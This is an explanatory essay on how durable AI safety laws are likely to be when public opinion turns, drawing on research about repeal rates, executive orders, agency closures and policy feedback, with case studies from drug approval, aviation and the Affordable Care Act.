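# How durable AI safety regulations are when public opinion turns

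## What it means for an AI safety rule to last

AI safety regulation is law intended to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems can cause, from a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice to a large-scale cyberattack. Most of it is too new to have much of a track record. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. California and New York passed laws in 2025 for the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and Illinois followed in July 2026. Predicting which of these laws would survive a political backlash therefore requires reasoning partly from older rules on other technologies, such as cars, nuclear power and medicines.

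Public support does not always protect AI rules. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, including most Republicans and most Democrats, and only 12% wanted less. Yet governments have taken back several AI rules. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it had taken effect, and the EU has postponed a large part of the AI Act. New rules have also had trouble advancing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the US House of Representatives over the summer of 2026 had reached the floor by mid-September.

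General support for regulation therefore does not protect any particular rule. The reason depends on what happens to the rule, what the public has turned against, and who is pushing for change.

### Three layers of durability

Durability is how far a rule stays in law, keeps its content and still has officials enforcing it years after its adoption. A rule can fail on any one of these even if the others seem intact. For example, a law might require every frontier developer to hire an independent safety auditor each year. A legislature could repeal the law, or keep it but narrow the definition of "developer" until hardly any company qualifies. It could also leave the text unchanged and cut the budget of the office that reads the audits. Someone who counted only repeals would conclude that the law survived in the last two cases.

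Political scientists have no settled definition of durability. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy called *Durable by Design?*, distinguishes a policy's means (the tax or regulation that carries it out), its goals and its outcomes. The first two correspond roughly to text and content. The third is a stricter test than enforcement, because the policy must have produced the effects its designers expected. That is hard to judge for AI safety. Many of the rules exist to prevent rare catastrophes, and a year without one is weak evidence that a rule worked. Outsiders can at least check whether an agency opens investigations and collects fines.

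Scholars also disagree about how much a rule can change and still count as the same rule. One definition that the chapter reviews requires a law to persist "in its original form without significant change", while others count a policy as more durable if it grows stricter over time. The first definition fits AI badly, because a law amended to keep up with new models would count as a failure. It makes more sense to ask whether the protection remains, even if the wording has changed.

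According to the chapter, there is no accepted minimum time a rule must survive to count as durable, though researchers often use at least one electoral cycle. The AI Act will not even be fully in effect until August 2028.

### How a rule fails

Repeal is the most obvious way for a rule to end. Australia put a price on carbon emissions in 2012, and its parliament abolished the price in 2014 after a change of government.

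Replacement is harder to spot, because a law on the same subject remains. Colorado still has an AI law, but its 2026 act on automated decisions is narrower than the law it replaced. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (unlawful differences in how software treats groups of people). According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act mainly gives consumers notice, an explanation after a bad outcome, and the right to request human review.

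A delay changes when a rule takes effect but not what it says. In 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or as safety parts of regulated products. Those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028. One official reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, because the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. So a delay can have an honest practical cause, but it also gives opponents more time to seek deeper changes while no company has yet spent much on complying.

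Preemption happens when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food in July 2016, and a looser federal labelling law displaced the state's later that month. State AI laws have faced a similar threat since December 2025, when President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge those he considered too burdensome. Six months later, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over one, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

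Courts can end a rule that every elected branch still supports or has not repealed. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting. Courts can also suspend a rule temporarily. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes how a federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law while a lawsuit was pending. The order came on April 27, 2026, and the governor signed the replacement on May 14, before any final ruling against the original law.

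A rule can also stay in law but lose its funding or its enforcers. In December 2011 the US Congress left the text of the efficiency standards for light bulbs unchanged but barred the Department of Energy from spending money to enforce them.

The last way a rule can lose its force, obsolescence, requires no opponent. The standard example in *The Quest for Durability* is a welfare benefit that nobody raises with inflation, so that it buys less each year under the same statute. Scholars call this "drift", and it can happen faster in AI. California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the very largest models at the time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then disclosed that most of the models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the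 frontier, had used less than that. A post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The worry seems directionally right, though a reply in the same thread noted that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, not all, so the biggest ones may still exceed the threshold. Nobody weakened the California definition, but it stayed fixed while developers got more out of each operation.

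### Four ways for opinion to turn

The phrase "public opinion turned" can describe four quite different events, and they threaten different rules.

People can turn against the rule itself. They notice that it harms or inconveniences them, or believe that it does, and want it gone. This is how people usually picture a backlash. There is little sign of one against AI safety laws so far, perhaps because few people have had any contact with such a law.

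People can also pay less attention to an issue, which lowers its salience, without changing their views on it. AI's salience has been rising. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of Americans who put it among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. It could fall again, and even at its height it was far behind the cost of living. Once a rule's supporters stop watching, it is easy to weaken through a quiet amendment, even though it may poll as well as ever.

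In 2026, public opinion is turning against AI itself. By March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to the survey behind Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). More than twice as many people oppose new data centers in their area as support them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Journalists who write of an "AI backlash" usually mean this opposition to the technology, which is close to the opposite of a backlash against regulation. It makes safety law harder for politicians to weaken, but it can also lead to cruder rules. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that proposal alongside one from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and reports that senators expected none of it to advance.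 A crude rule may still be right, and someone who thinks that no one could control such a system will find a ban proportionate. But a rule that legislators write in a hurry, with little thought about whom it covers or how anyone would check compliance, gives its opponents more to attack later.

Finally, opinion can split along party lines. Overall support may hardly change, but voters adopt their party's position, and the rule's survival then depends on who won the last election. Opinion on AI had not clearly split this way in 2026. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI in March. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that few Americans in October thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In Navigator's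 October survey, support for more regulation was 13 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, but the survey asked a different question from the March poll, so comparing the two gives poor evidence of a widening gap.

### Publics, organised interests and misinformation

Three forces affect a rule once it exists. The first is the general public, which can punish or reward politicians but thinks about most laws only occasionally.

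Organised interests, meaning the companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups that can lobby, sue or spend on elections, follow regulation all the time. Safety regulation gives some of them a strong motive to act, because it tends to concentrate costs on a few firms and spread the benefits thinly over everyone else. Their aims differ. The technology trade association TechNet publicised a finding from its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy, which helps anyone who wants Congress to override the states. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many allies asked for binding federal standards as a floor, with the states free to go further. Both camps can claim public support. The 75% figure does not settle which of them has it, since a voter can want one national policy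 and want it to be strict.

Misinformation, the third force, means false or misleading claims about what a rule requires, what it costs or what it has caused. It affects rules mostly through the other two forces. For example, a false claim that an audit law will outlaw hobbyists' software can turn voters against a rule that would never affect them and give lobbyists a more appealing argument than their clients' compliance costs.

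### The kinds of AI safety measure

The term "AI safety rule" covers measures that have little in common politically. In the United States, the most demanding ones discussed below exist only as proposals. Several of the examples come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three main federal bills under consideration in early December 2026.

- Transparency and incident-reporting rules oblige developers to publish how they plan to prevent catastrophes and to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong.
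- Outside audits put an independent reviewer in a position to check whether a developer follows its own safety policies, a requirement that Illinois added to the California and New York model in the law covered by Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.
- Whistleblower protection forbids companies to punish employees who report dangers.
- Government testing has public officials examine a model for dangerous abilities, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place the examiners inside the companies.
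- Approval before release works like a licence: under the proposed MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until the government had agreed.
- Limits on capability cap how powerful AI systems may become or how quickly, and the SAFE draft would let a federal body require companies to keep to such bounds.
- Liability rules make developers pay for harm that their systems cause, including, in the SAFE draft, actions against third parties that the developer never intended.
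- Chip export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI processors to rival countries, chiefly China, and depend heavily on enforcement, as Congress was reminded when it questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia in December 2026 about chips allegedly diverted there.
- Rules on chatbots for children restrict how conversational AI may interact with minors, and both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have adopted them.

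### Durable rules can be bad rules

A rule's survival does not make it a success. On climate, *The Quest for Durability* points out that some of the most durable farming and transport policies lock in polluting ways of producing and travelling, and that environmentalists spend much of their effort trying to dislodge them. With AI, legislators may also have misjudged the risks they are regulating, which is an argument for keeping the rules easy to correct.

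Some critics already argue that a flawed AI law can do harm by lasting, though they disagree about whether the flaw is strictness or weakness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the EU's postponement bought time without repairing it. On her account, the Act's high-risk requirements have been too durable. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers the bill too weak, and he worries that passing it could use up the current political opportunity and forestall stronger regulation later. If he is right about that, the bill would do more damage the longer it lasted.

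## How often laws survive

Hashim worries that a weak federal bill could hold off a stronger one. That worry is more serious if laws usually stay in force for decades than if Congress rewrites them every few years. Researchers cannot yet measure how long AI laws last, but they have measured it for state referendums, acts of Congress, executive orders and government agencies.

Many studies of how long laws last use a hazard rate, the chance that a law still in force at the start of a year will end during that year. Small differences in this rate compound over time. At a constant 1% a year, about 90% of laws remain after ten years (0.99^10) and roughly 61% after fifty. At 5% a year, about 60% remain after ten years (0.95^10) and roughly 8% after fifty. Real hazards also vary from year to year. A law that faces a 10% risk in one year out of every ten, and none in the other nine, has an average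 hazard of 1%, but its supporters only need to worry in the year when it is at risk.

### Close referendums

A law's survival does not show how much its passage mattered. A popular rule may still be in force after forty years because voters wanted it all along, and if it had failed the first time, it might have passed soon afterwards. To address this problem, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff (2023), traced what became of more than 800 policies on which US states had held close referendums since 1900 in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* In each case, the result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%.

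The method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day might have reversed the results, but only the first becomes law. If the narrow winners are much more likely than the narrow losers to be in force decades later, passage itself is the likely cause, because the two groups were so similar beforehand.

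Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly won were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly lost. Many of the losing policies were passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but the gap narrowed little after that.

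The 80% figure measures survival and corresponds to an average chance of repeal of only about 0.2% a year. A constant 1% would have left 37% of the winning policies in force after a century. The 0.2% slightly understates turnover, because a policy that a state repealed and later restored is still in force at the end. The 40-point gap measures how much the original vote still matters, so it is the relevant figure for Hashim's worry.

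Freitas-Groff found that high-impact policies persisted about as much as low-impact ones, whether he rated their impact himself or used official projections of their effect on public finances. This suggests that the surviving laws are not mostly trivial ones that nobody bothers to repeal. Measured persistence was higher when he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, because states often repeal such laws.

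Freitas-Groff also suggests that passing a policy adds, on average, at least 100 years to the time it is in place, whereas charities that fund policy campaigns often assume about five. His estimate is a bold extrapolation from data that begin in 1900. When a commenter objected that a longer period should go with smaller yearly benefits, Freitas-Groff said he could see using 50 to 100 years but still considered five to ten far too low.

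### Fading attention

Declining public attention is the explanation that best fits Freitas-Groff's data. Referendums tend to happen when interest in an issue is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards its normal level, and few people care enough to reopen the question, even if a majority would now vote the other way. He found no evidence for the rival explanation, policy feedback, in which having a policy in place increases support for it over time. He found slight signs of backlash against the policies that passed.

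Fading attention can protect a law if its opponents lose interest, but as noted earlier, it makes a rule easy to weaken if only its supporters do. Most people who voted against a local tax eventually stop thinking about it. A company that must pay for a safety audit every year has a continuing reason to remember the audit law, so fading attention may protect AI rules less well than it protected the average state referendum.

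Few features of a policy predicted how long the original vote would matter, but three that did are relevant to AI. Low persistence can mean either that states repealed more of the policies that passed or that campaigners revived more of the ones that failed.

Policies that received a lot of news coverage before the vote were less persistent. A proposal to ban superintelligence will attract far more coverage than one about the format of incident reports. If the pattern holds, a victory or defeat for the ban is less likely to last than one for the reporting rule. The rise in public attention to AI during 2026 would also make the outcomes for all AI rules somewhat less durable.

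Policies that directly affected many people were also less likely to persist. Rules on chatbots for children affect millions of families, while the frontier laws in California and New York directly bind only a handful of developers, so on this measure the frontier laws look more likely to last. But Freitas-Groff describes the influence of public interest on persistence as "not a hugely dramatic effect", and the small number of developers is less reassuring because they are some of the richest companies in the world.

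The third feature is room to bargain over the amount, though Freitas-Groff's evidence for it is only suggestive. In his case studies of Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. Most AI safety rules contain numbers that legislators can adjust, such as the computing threshold, the size of the fine or the date the duties begin. A simple prohibition leaves less to negotiate. Advocates who lose a vote on mandatory audits therefore have a decent chance of getting a milder version later, and opponents who cannot repeal an audit law can ask for a higher threshold.

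### Repeal and amendment in Congress

Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of federal legislation. However, in *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed the federal domestic programs that Congress created between 1971 and 2003 and found that terminations and restructurings were common, contrary to the usual view that federal programs are more or less immortal. They argue that a Congress is most likely to kill, cut or transform the programs it inherits when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them.

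Outright repeal of a major law also follows changes in party power. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and found that they came in spikes. No government publication lists these repeals, so they used old newspapers and reference books to identify them. According to their summary in LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeals were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long time in the minority.

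These two conditions reinforced each other. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995 after decades as the usual minority, Ragusa and Birkhead's model predicted that one standard deviation more unity (a fairly large but not extreme increase) would raise the probability of repeal by 208%, slightly more than tripling it. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, extra unity made no difference. The Republican Congresses of those years later repealed the core of the Glass-Steagall Act, a 1933 banking law, even though it had been in force for more than sixty years.

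Even a united party that has clearly promised to repeal a law can fail to do so. Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse*, opens with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it over six years and won full control of the government, but failed to repeal most of it in 2017.

Because repeals come in spikes, a few quiet years after enactment are weak evidence that an AI law will last. The spikes also make it important which party a law is associated with. A party that regains its majority will first target the laws its opponents are proudest of, and AI safety laws do not yet clearly belong to either party. Ragusa and Birkhead found that tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, along with wartime laws once the war was over.

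Research on amendment, as opposed to repeal, seems to conflict. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined how long significant federal laws lasted before Congress changed them. Laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than those from strong, unified ones. The chance of later amendment also depended on whether, at enactment, government was divided (no single party held the presidency and both chambers) and whether the House and Senate disagreed. Michelle Whyman argues in her dissertation, *The roots of legislative durability*, that compromise helps laws last. She recorded the lifespans of all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, and found that the most durable had usually gone through long deliberation and more than one committee in each chamber.

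The two results may be compatible because the studies measure different things. Maltzman and Shipan count any amendment to a law, including one that strengthens it, while Whyman follows individual provisions. A hard-fought compromise could be amended often and still keep most of its provisions. Whyman's measure is probably more relevant to an AI law, which needs updating as models change, though neither study shows whether the protection itself survived.

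Whyman also found that provisions lasted longer if Congress voted on them before the last moments of a session and if the bill contained no unrelated material. An AI clause added to a spending bill on the final night would have neither advantage. Haste may not be the cause, though, since legislators may save that route for provisions too contentious to pass any other way.

### Executive orders and agencies

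A US president can issue an executive order, a written instruction to the federal government, without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it just as easily. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied what determines how long these orders last, using orders issued between 1937 and 2013. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) replicated her main findings and extended the data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders.

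Of non-ceremonial executive orders, 74% had never been revoked. That figure mixes orders from the 1930s with others a few months old, so it doesn't show how likely an order is to survive to a given age. A better guide is the chance of revocation during the next full presidential term, which averaged 11%, or about 3% a year if spread evenly over the four years. The chance over the term was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued while one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

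Averages like these don't show that some orders are revoked and reinstated as the presidency changes party. Lowande and Poznansky cite the rule barring US foreign aid to organisations that provide abortions. Reagan introduced it, and since then Democratic presidents have dropped it and Republican ones have brought it back. Most revocations are less dramatic, and the majority were made by presidents of the same party as the one who issued the order.

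Orders also lasted longer when their results were hard to undo. Later presidents revoked 21% of the orders that directly moved, released or set aside government property, personnel or information, compared with 30% of the rest. A president can cancel a declassification policy but cannot make documents secret again once they are published. President Biden's revoked AI order consisted largely of instructions to agencies, which are easy to reverse.

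AI rules depend on agencies to enforce them, and agencies close more often than their reputation suggests. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* summarises work by the political scientist David Lewis, who found that 251 of the 426 US administrative agencies established since 1946, or 59%, had ceased to exist by 1997. If all of them had dated from 1946, that would mean about 1.7% of the surviving agencies closed each year. Many were younger, so the true average rate was higher. It was at least eight times the rate for Freitas-Groff's narrow winners, although an agency's work may continue elsewhere after it closes. One of the agencies that closed was the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technology.

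An agency's risk of being closed does not necessarily fall each year, either. According to the model in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk can rise after a quiet start. A new AI safety office might get through its first budget easily because politicians have not yet formed a view of it.

### Applying these rates to AI

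Close referendums are an unusual sample because they split voters almost evenly, whereas AI regulation in general has roughly two-thirds support in polls. Freitas-Groff thinks his results broadly carry over, partly because he sees similar patterns in legislation and in states that require a supermajority. In his simulation, persistence after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support, because popular measures that fail are more likely to pass later. He has too few observations on any single subject to say whether technology regulation is different.

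A policy can also count as surviving in these data even if it has little effect. Freitas-Groff treats a policy as in place if some version of it is, so Colorado's narrower replacement for its 2024 AI law might well count. Executive orders can also remain in force after they have served their purpose. In 1986 the Reagan administration revoked more than 360 at once, all of which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. A count of active orders made just before then would have included them all.

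The speed of AI is probably the biggest reason for caution. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies survive politics so well that technological obsolescence may be a greater threat to their impact, and he names transformative AI as something that could make a policy irrelevant within decades. California's computing threshold began to look outdated within about a year. A hazard of 0.2% a year measures the risk that a state will remove a law, and is of very little use in predicting whether a definition written in 2025 will still cover the most dangerous models in 2030.

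## How a rule creates its own supporters and opponents

Survival rates describe the average law, but a particular law can do better or worse because it changes who cares about it. An auditing firm that earns money from audits required by statute and the companies that pay for those audits will both notice a repeal bill. This is an example of policy feedback, broadly defined as the effect an existing policy has on later politics by changing what people and groups want, know and can do. The feedback is self-reinforcing if it strengthens support for the policy, and self-undermining if it strengthens opposition or support for an alternative. Many policies produce both, and the balance can shift over the years.

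### What a policy gives people and what it teaches them

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book about tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". A tariff raises profits in the industry it protects, so the industry has a reason to defend the tariff and more money to do it with.

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) distinguishes resource effects from interpretive effects. Resource effects come from the money, legal powers and incentives that a policy provides. In Sweden, for example, the government let unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy about what is normal or what the government thinks of them. Support for smoking bans rose in France, Germany and the Netherlands after the bans came in, perhaps because people got used to smoke-free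 bars.

A new policy can also organise its opponents. Pierson cites the US regulatory laws of the early 1970s, many of which applied to a wide range of industries. These laws made executives in very different businesses aware of their common interests, and they formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable to represent them all. A law on AI in hiring or lending carries a similar risk, since it can reach banks, hospitals and retailers. A law on frontier AI doesn't apply to most businesses, so they have less reason to help developers fight it.

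In later work, Pierson stressed that people also build their plans around a rule. They pay set-up costs, learn how to comply, benefit from others following the same rule and come to expect it to continue. A company that has spent money on safety staff and reporting procedures cannot recover it if the legislature repeals the law, so even a former opponent may decide that another change isn't worth the trouble. People take time to adapt in these ways, which is one reason a law is especially vulnerable if its opponents win power soon after it passes.

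Joe Soss and Sanford Schram argued that a policy's effect on general public opinion depends on how visible the policy is and how close it is to people's own lives. They studied the 1996 US welfare reform, which introduced the time limits and work requirements that voters had said they wanted. The public did not become more willing to spend money on welfare afterwards, or warmer towards the people receiving it. The reform was highly visible, but most Americans neither received cash welfare nor knew anyone who did. Mortgage tax breaks, by contrast, are worth a lot to the households that get them but are less visible, since many people don't think of them as a government benefit.

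### How policies undermine themselves

Much of the early research explained why policies last. Alan Jacobs and R. Kent Weaver instead described three ways a policy can produce its own opposition.

An organised group may support a law, or let it through, and then turn against it after losing more than it expected. European support for biofuels began with a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. Some of that coalition turned against the policy once its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the EU cut back its support without ending it. Complex laws on new subjects are the most likely to produce such surprises, and most AI laws are of this kind.

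Politicians use voters' aversion to loss, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining something of equal value. A law that helps two families and harms one can therefore give its opponents the better campaign advertisement, especially if the harm comes first.

The last is a growing number of alternatives. A law's opponents may have nothing to put in its place, which protects it until dissatisfied companies, campaigners or researchers develop a substitute. Alternatives for regulating AI are multiplying quickly, and already include liability rules, licensing and a single federal standard. Colorado's legislators probably found it easier to drop their AI law in 2026 because they could replace it with a milder one instead of leaving the subject unregulated. New alternatives can also be stricter than the existing rule, so having more of them makes a particular law less durable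 but doesn't always reduce safety.

None of this makes a backlash inevitable. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of *Countermobilization* (2023), Eric Patashnik expects one when opponents have motives, means and opportunities together. The motive is usually that a policy takes away something people have, or seems to. The means are money and organisation. The opportunities are places to fight the policy, and the United States has many, including courts, state legislatures and Congress. Frontier AI developers have the means and the opportunities, so whether they mount a backlash depends mostly on how strong their motive is.

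Patashnik also argues that backlash has become more common. He examined 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash". The five years with the most articles were 1964, 1966, 2016, 2017 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered subjects such as health care, trade and immigration. Some of the increase may only show that journalists now use the word more readily.

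Patashnik's main explanation is party polarisation. When elections are close and voters distrust the other side, the party that loses a vote on a law can gain by continuing to fight it. Conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, after Congress created it in 1965, but their successors fought the Affordable Care Act for a decade. He also blames the growth of government, because more policies give more groups something to lose.

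SoRelle admires the book but thinks its definition of backlash may include ordinary lobbying. She suggests keeping the word for people who feel a policy lowers their status. By that definition, an AI company that fights an audit law because of its cost is engaging in normal politics rather than backlash. The distinction has some practical value because a company that objects to the cost might accept a narrower law, whereas people who feel demoted are harder to satisfy with an amendment.

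### Drug approval

Drug approval is a strong example of self-reinforcing feedback in safety regulation. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better safety evidence and never approved the drug. A Senate bill to tighten drug regulation had been struggling when newspapers reported her story in July 1962. Congress passed a stronger version that October without a dissenting vote.

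The 1962 amendments required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. They also required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug. Previously, a company could start selling one if the agency had not objected by a deadline.

Drug companies adapted by building large clinical trial departments, and an industry grew up to run trials for them. Approval also became valuable to the companies that obtained it, because it persuades doctors to prescribe a drug and insurers to pay for it, and keeps out competitors who lack the evidence. When a federal judge in Texas moved in 2023 to suspend the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, hundreds of pharmaceutical executives signed a letter defending the agency's authority. Most of their companies did not make the drug, but if a judge could undo its approval,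 their own drugs' approvals were at risk too.

The FDA's drug approval rules also created opponents. Seriously ill patients wanted drugs sooner, and in 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters. In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs faster, based on early signs of benefit, and Congress let it charge companies fees in return for quicker reviews. These fees now pay for well over half of the human drug review programme. They let the FDA hire more staff, but they also give the industry leverage, because Congress has to renew the fee system every five years.

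The standard of evidence has since loosened further. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial with supporting evidence in place of the usual two, and in 2018 it let some dying patients try unapproved drugs without the agency's permission. The Trump administration cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that they would normally ask for only one main trial.

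The requirement for FDA approval has lasted more than sixty years, but the amount of evidence needed to meet it has fallen. That fits the interests of drug companies, which need doctors to trust FDA approval but would each like their own drugs to get through with fewer trials. The industry's support probably doesn't fully explain the law's survival, since the public also remembered thalidomide.

### Early commercial aviation

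US aviation companies wanted a regulator from the start, whereas the drug industry learned to value its own over time. In the early 1920s there were no federal safety rules for pilots or aircraft, and crashes by careless operators frightened passengers, insurers and investors away from the careful ones too. Manufacturers and operators lobbied for federal regulation, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926 authorised the government to license pilots and certify aircraft. It also provided for airways with beacons and other navigation aids, which gave the industry a benefit it could see immediately.

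*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) includes commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet as past cases that may offer lessons for AI. The parallel with flight is closest if an accident at one AI company would scare customers away from all of them. But so far AI companies have won customers very quickly without a federal safety certificate, so they have less reason to ask for one than the airlines did.

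Organised beneficiaries of a rule can still lose, as happened in US aviation. The government controlled fares and routes, which protected established airlines from competition. Most of the large airlines opposed ending these controls, but Congress voted in 1978 to end them while keeping the safety rules.

### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) nearly failed politically before it gained support. It subsidised private insurance, expanded Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), restricted how insurers could treat sick customers and charged a penalty to many people who went without cover. President Obama had promised that people who liked their plans could keep them, but in late 2013 insurers cancelled millions of plans that did not meet the new rules. Opponents of the law could then campaign on a loss that people had actually suffered.

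The benefits did less for the law's popularity than its drafters might have hoped. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* (Jacobs and Mettler, 2018) tries to explain why, using repeated interviews with the same people between 2010 and 2014 to track how their opinions changed with their experience of the law. The researchers expected party loyalty and distrust of government to compete with personal experience, and burdens such as taxes to matter as well as benefits. People who benefited did credit the law with improving their access to insurance or care, but their overall opinion of it still depended on their party and their trust in government.

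This changed when Republicans won the power to repeal the law. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022), in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, extended the interviews to 2018, for five rounds in all. They found that the threat increased support among people on low incomes and people who had not previously noticed the law affecting their lives. It also made Democrats more likely to vote on health care and Republicans less likely to. The researchers give two explanations: the threat made people pay attention to benefits they had taken for granted, and the prospect of losing those benefits upset them more than getting them had pleased them.

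The Senate came within one vote of removing critical parts of the Affordable Care Act in 2017. Congress did end the penalty for going without insurance, which may have helped the rest of the law by removing one of its least popular features. Support for the law was not strong enough to preserve the more generous subsidies that Congress added in 2021 and let expire at the end of 2025.

It is hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere. Much else changed in American politics between 2016 and 2018, and Mettler and colleagues expect the effect mainly for policies that meet basic needs. Someone who might lose cancer treatment has an obvious reason to care about repeal, but few people would care as much about the repeal of a law that makes AI developers publish their safety plans.

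### How much the public reacts

The ACA's early years were not unusual. In *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, Larsen (2019) collected 65 published studies containing 578 estimates of how policies affected individuals' attitudes or political participation. Most of the estimates that he could test were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. Where he could put the effects on a common scale, an increase of one standard deviation in a policy was associated with an average change of 0.13 standard deviations in the outcome, which he describes as "not large".

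The true average may be even smaller, because journals tend to prefer papers that find an effect. Effects were larger on participation, such as voting, than on general political attitudes. Larsen found no evidence that policies closer to people's lives had larger effects, which counts against Soss and Schram's argument. This finding isn't decisive, because few of the studies followed the same people as their experience of a policy changed.

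Most of this research concerns welfare, education and health policies, which give people something they can use. The benefits of safety regulation are harder to notice, so it would probably do no better at winning support. Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, warn that policies "do not automatically or even necessarily" create the conditions that make them hard to reverse. Freitas-Groff's research on referendums likewise found no sign that having a policy in place increased support for it. Advocates of AI regulation would therefore be unwise to assume that a law will become popular just because it works. The evidence for feedback through organised groups comes more from case studies, which tend to feature policies that succeeded.

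### Who would defend an AI safety rule?

The main benefit of many AI safety rules is that they prevent disasters. A developer knows exactly what an audit cost, but nobody can identify a cyberattack that the audit prevented. Rules on chatbots for children may get more public support, because parents can see the danger and know children who use the products.

Americans could see the thalidomide disaster that the FDA had spared them because it happened in other countries. An AI disaster in a place with weaker rules might similarly show people what their own rules had prevented. Published reports of near misses could have a weaker effect of the same kind, but near misses could also convince people that the rules don't work.

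Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts rarely ask whether a proposal will build a supportive constituency after it passes. For most AI safety rules, that constituency would have to come from organised groups.

In theory, insurers have a motive to support safety rules, because they lose money when disasters happen. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not justified it. But an insurer has this motive only if it covers the risk. In late 2025, several large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Insurers that can exclude these claims have little reason to lobby for AI safety rules. Liability laws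 that lead developers to buy insurance could therefore help other safety rules last.

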